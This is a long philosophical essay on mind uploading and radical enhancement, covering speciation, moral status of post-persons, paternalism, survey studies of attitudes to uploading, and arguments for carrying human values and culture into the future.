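If the singer uploaded and her neighbours did not, they would live alongside someone they had known since childhood who could now outthink them, copy herself and perhaps outlive their great-grandchildren. Bernal had expected changes of this kind to divide humanity in two. From the late 1990s, biologists, lawyers and philosophers worked out several ways this could happen. The changed and the unchanged might stop having children together, stop understanding each other, or hold very unequal power, and one group's lives might come to matter more morally than the other's. Any of these barriers can exist without the rest, so an upload who could not have children with anyone in the village might still write home every week and be understood.

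### Reproduction and ancestry

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. A tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that their families have accumulated over generations. They run the economy and the media, while the "naturals" do the low-paid work. The division develops without anyone planning it, because parents buy genetic advantages for their children for the same reason they now buy early schooling, and the enhanced prefer to marry one another, so the advantages build up among the GenRich. Silver expected the two castes to become separate species that could not interbreed.

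In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a treaty against this prospect. Their Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require states to outlaw starting a pregnancy with cloned embryos, or with embryos or reproductive cells that carry deliberate, heritable alterations. They argued that no scientist or company has the right to redesign the species, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could decide to do so. A ban would shift the burden of proof to those who wanted to proceed, because they would first have to get the law changed. They conceded that cloning could save the species if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but saw no such need.

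Annas and colleagues argued that people who can clone a child will want to improve on the original. If the attempts succeed, they wrote, a new species will emerge, and its members will probably regard unchanged humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Unchanged humans may see this coming and kill the newcomers first. Because the violence could start on either side, Annas and colleagues called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction. They dismissed the hope that everyone might get the improvements, because fewer than one person in ten had modern medical care.

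Even a much narrower treaty failed. France and Germany had proposed a United Nations ban on human cloning, but in November 2003 a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks until late 2005, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Governments disagreed mainly about whether to ban cloning for medical research as well, and in 2005 the Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, which the first article of the broader treaty would have forbidden. A Chinese court later sent him to prison under existing law.

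Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, doubted that humanity would split into two species. He thought people would probably choose many different modifications, so modified people would form a continuum that overlapped with the unmodified. This is persuasive as long as people keep marrying across the whole range of abilities. In Silver's account, the castes separate because the GenRich stop marrying naturals, and a smooth spread of abilities would not by itself prevent that.

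Uploading creates a wider gap, since an upload has no eggs or sperm. The treaty would not cover it, because scanning a brain does not start a pregnancy. Yet the singer's upload would have entirely human ancestors and might have a daughter in the village. The break in ancestry would come later, as copies made more copies and fewer of them remembered any living relative with a body. If attachment to humanity is a feeling of kinship, as Finneron-Burns suggests, this gradual loss may matter more than whether the two groups can interbreed.

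### Mutual understanding

For Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?*, a journalist asked a married couple at a wedding reception whether they would upload themselves and live forever. The husband, a medical researcher, said yes at once because he wanted to see what came of his research over the next few centuries. His wife, who has a doctorate in art history, refused just as quickly because she thought of death as part of life and wanted to know what dying was like. Neither of them knew what the husband would be like after uploading.

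In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why such choices are difficult. She imagines that people can become vampires. Those who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. The change is *epistemically* transformative, because people can learn what it is like only by going through it, and *personally* transformative, because it alters what they care about. People usually decide by weighing how good and how likely each outcome is. Would-be vampires can't do this, because they don't know what a vampire's life is like and will judge it afterwards by a vampire's preferences. Paul says much the same about having a first child.

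The singer likewise can't tell what a day would be like at a thousand times her present speed. Her upload might remember every village wedding but no longer understand what she had enjoyed about them. If she asked people who had already uploaded, they would probably say they were glad. Their answer would be weak evidence, because uploading may have changed the standards they judge it by.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that this ignorance is one more kind of uncertainty, which decision theory can handle. Suppose the singer rates her present life at 50. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that life as an upload would be worth 100 to her and a 40 percent chance that it would be worth −20. Its expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−20) = 52, so she should upload. If she lowers the first chance to 55 percent, the value drops to 46 and she should stay. A small change in her guess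 can therefore reverse the answer. The method also doesn't settle whether she should use her present values or the upload's. An upload with no interest in songs might give 100 to a life that the singer would now give 10. Paul suggests that people instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become. This suits the curious husband but gives his wife no reason to follow him.

At first, changed humans would understand unchanged ones better than the reverse, because an upload with intact memories would remember being human. Bostrom points out that modern people, with their cars, hospitals and knowledge of the stars, might already seem posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. But a hunter-gatherer's baby raised in a city would learn to read like any other child, whereas no upbringing would enable an unchanged human to think a thousand times faster.

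### Egan's bridgers

In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), some biological humans of the late thirtieth century remain unmodified, while others have altered their bodies and brains in so many different ways that they can hardly talk to one another. The ancestors of one group, the dream apes, gave up language. The "bridgers" of Atlanta try to keep this barrier from forming by altering themselves in small steps, so that a series of people, each able to understand the next, connects very different kinds of mind.

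Whether such a chain would work depends partly on how much meaning each step loses. If a message passed through twenty steps and each preserved 95 percent of its meaning, about 36 percent would arrive (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, about 82 percent would arrive. People could repeat and check technical information along the way, but they would find it harder to check whether the meaning of a lament had survived.

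A difference in speed looks easier to divide. If twenty equal steps separated a villager from an upload who thought a thousand times faster, each person would think only about 1.4 times as fast as the one before, and neighbours in the chain could hold a conversation. But a song that takes the villager three minutes would still last fifty hours for the upload, however many people stood between them. To hear it at her own speed, she would need someone to record it and play it back faster.

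The bridgers would also have to be content to stay where they were. *Weak transhumanism* presents moderate enhancement as a path to radical enhancement, and someone comfortable with a series of small enhancements may see little reason to refuse the next. If everyone kept moving, no bridgers would remain near the village, and the villagers would lose the only bridgers they could talk to. The chain would need steady recruitment from the village or some reward for those who stopped halfway.

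In the novel, the bridgers face their hardest test when visitors from a society of software minds warn that a burst of radiation will soon strike the Earth. The bridgers bring together delegates from other communities and interpret for them. Many delegates understand the warning but suspect a trick to make them upload, and they cannot check the motives of beings so much more powerful than themselves.

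### Power and paternalism

Bostrom answers the fear of war by pointing out that societies already contain people of very unequal ability, and that laws and police stop the strong from enslaving the weak. The tallest 90 percent of the population could in principle band together and kill the shortest 10 percent, but they don't.

Height is a poor comparison, because tall people have little military advantage over short ones and little to gain by attacking them. Colonial history is less reassuring, because states that protected their own citizens fairly well enslaved and killed people overseas whom they could easily overpower. Bostrom himself makes an exception for beings so capable that one of them, or a small group, could take over the planet. He would require the creators of such a being to ensure it had humane inclinations, and he gives superintelligent machines as an example. An upload who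 could run a million fast copies of herself would be closer to this exception than to a tall person.

Who uploaded first would then matter a great deal. PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* reports a link between approval of the technology and a readiness to manipulate other people. Approving of uploading in a questionnaire is very different from doing it, but the finding gives some reason not to rely on the goodwill of the first uploads.

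The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, quoted in Scientific American, propose improving people's moral motivation with drugs, genetic selection or devices that affect the brain. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* objects that this would have to cover a whole society to work as its proponents claim, and that the attempt could damage equal relations between citizens even if it failed.

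Well-meaning successors could also take power from unchanged humans for the humans' own good. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler considered this in a 2009 essay on paternalism and cognitive enhancement. Most people think adults of ordinary intelligence should be free to make their own mistakes, yet the law sometimes lets guardians manage the affairs of adults with serious cognitive disabilities. If the difference in intelligence justifies guardianship, people as far above ordinary intelligence as those adults are below it could claim to be everyone else's guardians.

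A natural reply is that competence is a threshold. Someone who can understand a lease and look after her money is competent to run her own life, and being cleverer gives no one else the right to run it for her. But Wikler observed that the threshold depends on how difficult a society makes its tasks. Ordinary people can manage contracts and taxes largely because other ordinary people designed them. If enhanced people redesigned them for their own use, a villager who had always handled her own money might no longer be able to, even though she hadn't changed.

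*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a similar danger in politics. Adults already run democratic institutions that exclude children by law and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Greatly enhanced beings might think they were similarly entitled to set up a political system too complex for ordinary humans to take part in effectively.

These arguments explain how unchanged humans could become incompetent, but they don't establish a right to make them so. Someone who replaces a ramp with a staircase can't cite a wheelchair user's failure to climb it as a reason to take charge of her life. A guardian must also know what is good for the person in her care, and an upload who finds weddings too slow to bear is a bad judge of how much a villager should spend on one. The villagers might do better with separate courts, money and taxes that they could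 manage themselves, though this would begin to resemble Bernal's human zoo.

### Dignity and higher moral status

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that liberal democracy depends on the belief that all humans share an essential quality, which he called Factor X, that gives each of them a higher moral status than the rest of nature. In reply, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, in particular the right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence of character. He sees no reason why posthumans should lack either, since in his view dignity depends on what beings are and could become, not on where they came from. He also denies that recognising the moral status of posthumans must reduce that of humans. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property,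 women and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it.

The examples are good evidence that a society can admit new equals, but they don't cover newcomers who might have a claim to higher moral status than existing members. The ethicist Ronald Sandler told Scientific American that an enhanced person would still have obligations to him: "you still have to care about me." But those obligations wouldn't guarantee him equality, since people also have obligations to dogs and don't treat them as equals.

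The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that no being is likely to have a higher moral status than a person. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) sets out Buchanan's reasoning. On the Kantian view he discusses, a person is a being who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them. Everyone who reaches this threshold has the same status, even though some reason much better than others, so enhancing someone's reasoning produces an enhanced person, not a being of higher status. Buchanan warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", but finds the idea of a higher status unconvincing until someone can explain what it would require.

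Agar replies with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. No improvement above a strong threshold affects status, while above a weak threshold moderate improvements don't affect it but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students of unequal ability can both be in the intermediate class, with the advanced class still above them. Similarly, all human persons could have equal status because they all fall within one band.

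The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose argument Agar adopts, thinks that persons' protection against being sacrificed for the greater good has degrees, though it may seem impossible to strengthen. For example, it might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop its reactor from destroying a town. Suppose that saving some number of innocent people, *N*, would justify killing one innocent person. A being would have a higher status than a person if killing it to save *N* people were still wrong.

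Agar answers Buchanan's demand for a description by arguing that humans couldn't supply one even if a higher status existed, because fully understanding the mental capacity it required would mean having that capacity. For example, he says that people who really understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. He therefore relies on an inductive argument. The things humans know of already fall into three levels of status: rocks, sentient animals and persons. Practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit, so he thinks the vast range above humans probably contains at least one more level.

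Three levels of moral status, one of them for rocks, are a weak basis for induction. The existing levels also reflect differences in kind, since sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can give and answer reasons, unlike sheep. Better reasoning may not add another difference in kind. Once a computer can run any program, more speed and memory make it more useful without making it a new type of machine. If the ability to answer to reasons is similarly general, Buchanan has a strong case for his threshold. Agar would have humans defer to sincere enhanced beings, much as a moderately good mathematician defers to a better one. But those beings would be judging their own rank, and sincere people are often biased about that.

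The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that posthumans would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, notes that this comparison presupposes that Buchanan is wrong about the equality of all persons. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than DeGrazia, arguing that anyone who bases full moral status on the capacities of persons, and ranks animals lower, is committed to giving radically enhanced persons an even higher status.

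Humans with severe cognitive disabilities pose a problem for both sides. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) describes how philosophers have used the common belief that nobody may sacrifice such people to criticise the way humans treat animals. The belief also bears on enhancement. If these people have full moral status without advanced reasoning, their status must come from something else, and it is unclear why much greater reasoning ability should give anyone a higher status.

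DeGrazia tentatively prefers a view without levels of moral status. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that, on this Interests Model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, but those with more or stronger interests have larger claims on others, so one should normally save a human before a dog. But if a fire threatened both an upload who would otherwise enjoy ten thousand more years and a human neighbour with forty left, the model would seem to favour the upload.

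But an upload with a recent backup might lose only an afternoon's memories in the fire, in which case a rescuer should go to the neighbour first. *Weak transhumanism* cites J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement could lower moral status because enhanced beings would be less vulnerable.

### Whether higher beings would wrong those who remain

Agar believes that a higher moral status is possible, so he thinks it would be wrong to risk creating anyone who has it. He assumes that these "post-persons" would behave perfectly and treat ordinary persons exactly as they deserved, but he worries that ordinary persons would then deserve less protection than they do now.

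Agar argues that it may now be right to sacrifice a person in a "supreme emergency", to save a very large number of others. It seems wrong in a "supreme opportunity", where the sacrifice would bring a great benefit instead of preventing a disaster. Medical researchers, for example, may not kill a patient to find a cure, though they do kill monkeys. If persons have this protection because nothing ranks above them, they would lose it once something did. Post-persons descended from humans might find humans ideal for medical experiments, just as humans use monkeys because the two are related. Agar expects humans to get few benefits in return, since nobody would give a monkey an expensive Parkinson's treatment until every human patient had received it. No one has a duty to create post-persons, so he concludes that people should prevent post-persons' needs from arising by not creating them.

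This depends on why persons are protected. It might be because they can reason, which they could still do whoever else existed. Agar prefers to explain the protection by rank, because humans accept sacrificing lower beings for higher ones, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. But neither carrots nor monkeys can reason as persons do, so these examples fit both explanations equally well.

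Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are probably possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Monkeys are worse off because humans exist, but Douglas argues that this is a poor guide to how post-persons would affect humans, because humans often mistreat monkeys and the imagined post-persons mistreat nobody. The right comparison is with a world where humans treat animals only as morality allows. In that world, humans might owe animals so much compensation that the animals would be no worse off than if humans did not exist.

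Douglas also thinks other benefits could outweigh uncompensated harms. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world with only other animals. The persons would make the animals' lives worse but would often have rich and fulfilling lives themselves. It is not clear that adding them would be wrong, and the same may be true of adding post-persons to a world of persons. The case for adding post-persons is stronger if they are existing people who have changed and kept their identity, because those people gain protection for themselves.

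The singer would therefore gain something only if the upload is really her, but if her neighbours lost protection, they would lose it either way. Unlike the animals in the thought experiment, the neighbours can understand the proposal and refuse it. A justification that counts only the total of good lives gives no weight to their refusal, which seems a serious omission when the people deciding are their own relatives and friends.

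### Who condemns uploading

Bernal expected most people to find mechanised humans distasteful. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot and three further studies of reactions to uploading, with 952 participants in all. Participants filled in psychological questionnaires and read a story, based on Moravec's procedure, in which tiny machines move a scientist's mind to a computer and his old body collapses. They then rated the scientist's conduct on statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did."

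The table gives the main results as changes in approval, on a seven-point scale, for each one-point rise in a trait. Purity is a concern with decency, chastity and contamination. Sexual disgust includes reactions to things like overhearing strangers having sex.

| Study | Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, online | 268 Americans | −0.25 | not measured in the model | +0.10 | 20% |
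| Study 1, library | 160 people in Finland | −0.27 | not measured | +0.24 | 31% |
| Study 2, library | 221 people in Finland | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 | 32% |
| Study 3, online | 303 Finnish students | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 | 9% |

These effects are moderate. In Study 2, a participant who scored four points higher on purity than an otherwise similar one would approve of the scientist about one point less. In Study 3, the difference would be slightly more than half a point. Religious Americans were also more likely to condemn him, but religion had no separate effect in Finland once the model included moral attitudes. Fear of infection made no difference, and on average participants rated his actions below three out of seven for being disgusting or "dirty".

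Laakasuo and colleagues also varied the story at random. In Study 1, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and the destination had no detectable effect on approval. About forty people read each version, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Study 2 varied whether his heart stopped along with his brain and whether the story described how he felt afterwards, and neither made a detectable difference.

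People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading somewhat more, although this effect was no longer statistically significant in the final model. The researchers also report that people who condemned suicide approved of uploading more, and infer that participants did not regard uploading as a kind of death. This finding is doubtful because, by their own description, higher scores on the suicide scale mean greater *acceptance* of suicide, which would reverse the result. The effect also disappeared once they took moral attitudes into account.

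The link with sexual disgust may have to do with reproduction. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggested that the finding seems reasonable because nobody can have biological children with a digitised person. Uploads could multiply by division, like amoebas, and make sex obsolete. He later told PsyPost that his group had repeated the result "over and over again" but could not explain why mate selection should predict disapproval of uploading.

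The participants were volunteers, and the studies did not test whether science fiction makes people more accepting or whether accepting people read more of it. The ratings also concern what the scientist did, and may not predict whether people would welcome an uploaded sister home or support her right to vote.

A later survey of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, found that approval of mind uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. So villagers who expect to meet the singer's brother again may be among the least likely to approve of her decision.

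## Why human feeling and culture might be worth carrying over, 2003–2017

A villager who disapproved of the singer's upload might still hope that someone would be falling in love, grieving and singing long after the village was gone. It is harder to explain why it would matter if other minds took over and sang different songs, or none. Between 2003 and 2017, philosophers and writers on AI developed four main answers. Some are reasons to turn people into posthumans, but others support leaving people alone at least as well.

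### Bostrom and feelings beyond human reach

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argued that some posthuman lives would be extremely good and that most people now alive could benefit from living one, though he accepted that others would be wretched. He discussed three capacities that technology might raise far beyond the current human range: the capacity to stay healthy and active, the capacity to think, and emotion, which he described as the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

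His first premise is that people already value higher levels of these capacities. They pay for medicine and schooling, and many spend years trying to become calmer or less afraid. Those who have a lot of some ability often seem the most eager for more, so it would be odd if gaining more stopped being valuable exactly at the present human limit. His second premise is that posthumans could live in vastly more ways than humans can. He compared humanity to a tribe that has never left its valley. A sage who has climbed the ridge reports plains, forests and a sea, and the tribe would be unwise to assume that everything worth having is in the valley.

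Emotion is the hardest case to imagine. Bostrom pointed out that a young child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. Adults may be equally unable to understand feelings that no human brain can produce. In an earlier essay, *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he explained how such feelings could matter to people who cannot conceive of them. He borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's idea that something is a value for a person if she would want to want it after thinking clearly and becoming fully acquainted with it. On this view, the singer could have a reason today to seek an emotion nobody has ever felt.

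The range of unexplored ways of being presumably includes bad ones as well as good ones, so its size alone doesn't settle whether to explore it. Gifted people's enthusiasm for their abilities is also doubtful evidence because, as Bostrom conceded in a footnote, those who worked hardest to develop an ability may have wanted it more than others from the start. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), Vaccari considers Bostrom's argument the centrepiece of the liberal case for transhumanism, but rejects it.

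Bostrom's defence is that he claimed only that some posthuman lives would be very good, and people could aim for those. That saves his thesis, but the singer would still face Paul's problem of choosing a life she cannot assess in advance.

If the argument works, it supports augmenting people, and also uploading them if uploads can feel. It gives much weaker support for preserving their culture. Bostrom answered the worry that human art would bore posthumans by saying that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg may still delight in folk songs. He added that posthumans who could no longer enjoy simple things would create new cultural riches to make up for it. Posthumans might therefore still enjoy the laments, but his second answer implies that the laments are replaceable.

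### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was much less willing to trust an unfamiliar future. He argued roughly as follows in *Value is Fragile* (2009).

1. A good future has several ingredients, and some are so important that the others are worth almost nothing without them.
2. Humans care about these ingredients because of their particular evolutionary history, and most possible minds would not care about all of them.
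3. A mind powerful enough to shape the future will push it towards whatever that mind values and sacrifice the rest.
4. So unless the minds in control inherit human values in detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky gave three examples. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted only the feeling of discovery or love might give itself those feelings without discovering anything or meeting anyone. And a mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though he was not certain that such a mind was possible.

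*In Praise of Boredom* argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. It has to explore in order to learn, but exploration is only one part of an efficient strategy. Suppose a machine has a million evenings to fill and 200 songs to choose from. If it tries each song ten times, it uses 2,000 evenings, or 0.2 percent of the total, and can play its favourite on the other 998,000. Humans, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake. Competition might preserve some curiosity among machines, but only where it helped them compete.

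Yudkowsky expected critics to call him provincial for wanting the future to suit human tastes. He said he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, but he argued that the wish for such variety is itself a human value. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't share it, and a wonderful alien civilisation is unlikely to arise unless someone who wants one has some influence.

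In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how widely Yudkowsky's argument applies. He cites the researcher Katja Grace, who noticed that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of difference from human values. Each example removes an ingredient of those values completely, and it is less clear what happens when a mind cares about that ingredient, but too little.

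As a toy example, suppose an agent has 30 units of resources to divide among novelty (*n*), contact with reality (*r*) and felt experience (*e*), and that the true worth of the result is *n* × *r* × *e*. An agent with the right values gives each of them 10 units. An agent that gives novelty half its proper weight maximises √*n* × *r* × *e* instead, so it gives 6 units to novelty and 12 to each of the others.

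| Weight the agent gives novelty | Units for *n*, *r* and *e* | Worth if the ingredients multiply | Worth if they simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Half | 6, 12, 12 | 864 | 30 |
| None | 0, 15, 15 | 0 | 30 |

If the three ingredients are multiplied together, leaving one out is ruinous, but undervaluing it by half loses only about 14 percent of the value. If they are added instead, leaving one out loses nothing. Yudkowsky could answer that a real future has far more than three ingredients. The best argument Carlsmith has found for the stronger claim, though he doesn't consider it airtight, is that two standards may agree on familiar cases but diverge when a powerful mind searches for the most extreme case that one of them allows.

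Carlsmith's more serious objection is that the same reasoning would apply to many humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality. If small differences ruin everything under extreme optimisation, his friends are as dangerous to Yudkowsky's values as the paperclip machine. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that all humans would agree if they reflected for long enough. But he thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips.

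The argument is therefore strongest when one mind or set of values has complete control and entirely lacks some human concern. It supports passing on values but does not strictly require any human to survive, because an AI that cared about the right things would satisfy it. One attraction of uploading is that nobody would need to write the values down. An upload of the singer would already dislike repetition and would refuse a pleasant delusion that her brother was alive. That might change if she edited her own boredom, as Moravec expected uploads to do.

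### Cohen on keeping what already exists

Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to prefer the village's existing songs to equally varied and heartfelt songs that somebody might write later. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave one in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), where he defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. His premise was that some things are valuable in themselves, and that anyone who responds properly to such a thing cares about it as well as the quantity of value in it. In a passage quoted in Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Cohen considers someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, and so treats the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty.

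Cohen also recognised that a thing can matter because of its relation to a particular person. Both reasons apply to the laments. They are good songs, and the singer learned one of them from her grandmother the winter before her grandmother died.

The bias has limits. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays, expresses it as an inequality. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets for existing, then people should make the swap only if

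*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

If the village's songs are worth 100 and get an extra 20, the villagers should refuse a new tradition worth 110 but accept one worth 130. Bostrom hopes for enormously better lives, so he could accept Cohen's principle and still recommend the change. Much depends on the size of the extra value, Δ(*x*), and Bader complains that Cohen did not explain how to determine it.

Bader also objects to treating the bias as extra value. Suppose the villagers could adopt a tradition worth 115 or one worth 125. Only the second exceeds 120, so they should choose it. But if they adopt the first, it gains its own bonus of 20 and rises to 135, so they should then keep it, even though adopting it was a mistake. Bader thinks it would be better to give existing things a status that people must respect, without counting them as more valuable.

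Cohen's principle also has awkward results when people want to restore something. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, begins hosting kindergarten parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and that its members can then undo the changes. Cohen would surely have wanted them to, but his principle gives some reason to keep the college as it has become. Similarly, if a society of uploads deleted grief and later regretted it, the principle would give them some reason to stay griefless. Nebel points out that a more plausible conservatism would favour restoring the original. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) notes that a thing's historical significance can explain many of Cohen's cases. A deleted emotion would also have great historical significance.

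Applied to uploading, Cohen's argument depends on whether the upload is the same person as the singer. If she survives as the upload, nobody has been replaced. Otherwise, destroying her to create a slightly better performer is like destroying the statue, except that she has something to lose. In either case, Cohen gives the villagers a reason to keep singing their songs.

The implications for augmentation are less clear. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) used Cohen's ideas to build an argument against enhancement, on the ground that people have valuable features worth keeping. They concluded that this argument doesn't justify a sweeping objection and might even support enhancements that preserve those features, such as an implant that saved the singer's hearing. Danaher goes further in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*,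 arguing that people may need enhancement to maintain the values they now live by as technology changes the world around them. On this view, a village that refused every implant might lose its way of life sooner than one that accepted a few.

The case against radical change is stronger if people may also favour their own kind. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, consider the idea that humans may resist drastic departures from human nature simply because it is theirs, as parents may favour their own children. This argument doesn't require human nature to be better than the alternatives. Pugh and colleagues mention elsewhere that the philosopher Robert Adams suggested something similar in 1979, that people can legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species. But partiality towards one's own kind has limits,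 as it does for parents, and would not justify mistreating an upload who already existed.

### Scheffler and Frick on the survival of humanity

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how people would live if they knew no one would come after them. In his first case, people live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In the second, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no one new is born. Scheffler expects most people to be dismayed in both cases and to lose interest in much of what they were doing. Cancer research would seem pointless if no cure could arrive in time, and teaching songs to a pupil would lose much of its purpose if the pupil could never teach them to anyone.

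He reasoned that if so many activities would lose their point without later generations, people must already depend on those generations to live lives they value. In some respects, the existence of strangers after their deaths matters more to them than their own survival, since they carry on with those activities even though they know they will die.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected, in a reply in the same book, that plenty would still be worth doing. Music would still be beautiful, and a person in pain would still want relief. Scheffler could accept this, because he claimed only that much of what people value depends on the future. His evidence is also a guess about how people would feel, and he has to explain why they aren't dismayed already, even though the species will certainly end at some point. Handfield starts from that certainty and argues that the main reasons to postpone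 extinction come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will probably favour ending the species eventually, so those generations may face a tragic conflict.

The successors in Scheffler's cases are human, but they may not have to be. Another contributor to the book, Seana Shiffrin, asked whether people need the things they value to last or only need somebody to go on valuing something. The singer's teaching would have had a point if a society of uploads learned the laments and cared about them, but not if a server merely stored them. Scheffler's argument therefore gives some support to any kind of cultural heir that can care.

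Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, sought a reason to ensure humanity's survival that did not depend on what present people feel. He proposed that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it. Someone who values tigers in this way wants the species to survive, but does not want as many tigers as possible. This differs from the familiar argument that extinction would be bad because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Many philosophers reject the assumption behind that argument, because they think we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create more people just because they would be happy.

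The two answers disagree about Hanson's world, in which trillions of contented workers descend from about a thousand people. Judged by the number of happy lives, it is a triumph, but someone who values humanity for its own sake could mourn the thousands of languages and traditions that disappeared along the way. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes "further-loss views", on which extinction is bad for more than the harm of dying out, and both answers would fall among them. Torres contrasts these with views that find no further loss and views that welcome extinction.

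Frick left open what exactly has this final value. If it is reason, art and love, then conscious uploads could continue them, and he would have no objection if every biological human converted. If it is the biological line, converting everyone would destroy what he wants to sustain. His example of generations that each start from scratch suggests that he had more than the biological line in mind. Finneron-Burns remarks that "humanity" used in this way almost seems like a corporate entity, independent of its members.

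A partial reply is that nobody has to settle this if some people stay as they are. A world with both uploads and a living village would preserve humanity under either reading, provided the village still ran its own affairs and passed on its own memories, which is more than Bernal's human zoo would allow.

### Agar against radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar attacked Bostrom's hopes for posthuman life. He held that some experiences and relationships are valuable to humans because of the kind of beings humans are. A posthuman might have an excellent life by posthuman standards, he argued, but a human who became one would lose what had made life worth living, such as raising a child who is recognisably like oneself or running a hard race on human legs. Agar accepted moderate enhancement but objected to enhancement far beyond the human range.

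This objection holds even if uploading preserves identity. In later work discussed in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar distinguished whether someone remains the same individual from "what makes our continued existence meaningful or valuable". The upload could be the same person as the singer, with all her memories, and no longer care about anything she had wanted to live for.

*Humanity's End* also contains an argument against uploading modelled on Pascal's wager. If uploads aren't conscious, a person who uploads dies. If they are, she gains a better life, but by the time the technology exists, medicine may already offer her a long and healthy one. She would be risking her life for a comparatively modest improvement. The argument is persuasive for a healthy person with good doctors but has little force for someone with a week to live.

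Bostrom agreed that a better life is not always better for the person who would have to become someone else to live it. He imagined a man called Bloggs, who admits that Joseph Haydn's life is superior to his own. Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into Haydn, because he would lose all his memories, goals and personality on the way. A person becoming posthuman could avoid this, Bostrom argued, and he listed conditions that would help:

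- The changes add or improve abilities without removing old ones.
- They happen gradually, over a long time.
- The person chooses each step freely and competently.
- She can still use her old abilities from time to time.
- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change makes sense as part of her life story.

He added that growing up is already a drastic change. Adults have forgotten infancy and no longer care about its pleasures, yet no one thinks children should avoid adulthood.

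The comparison with childhood omits a difference that matters to Agar, which is that a child joins adults who have already grown up, while the first person in a village to upload leaves everyone behind. Bostrom's conditions address this better because they require her to keep her friends. An upload who could slow herself to the speed of ordinary speech might come home for every wedding and sing as she always had, but she would satisfy Agar only if she still wanted to.

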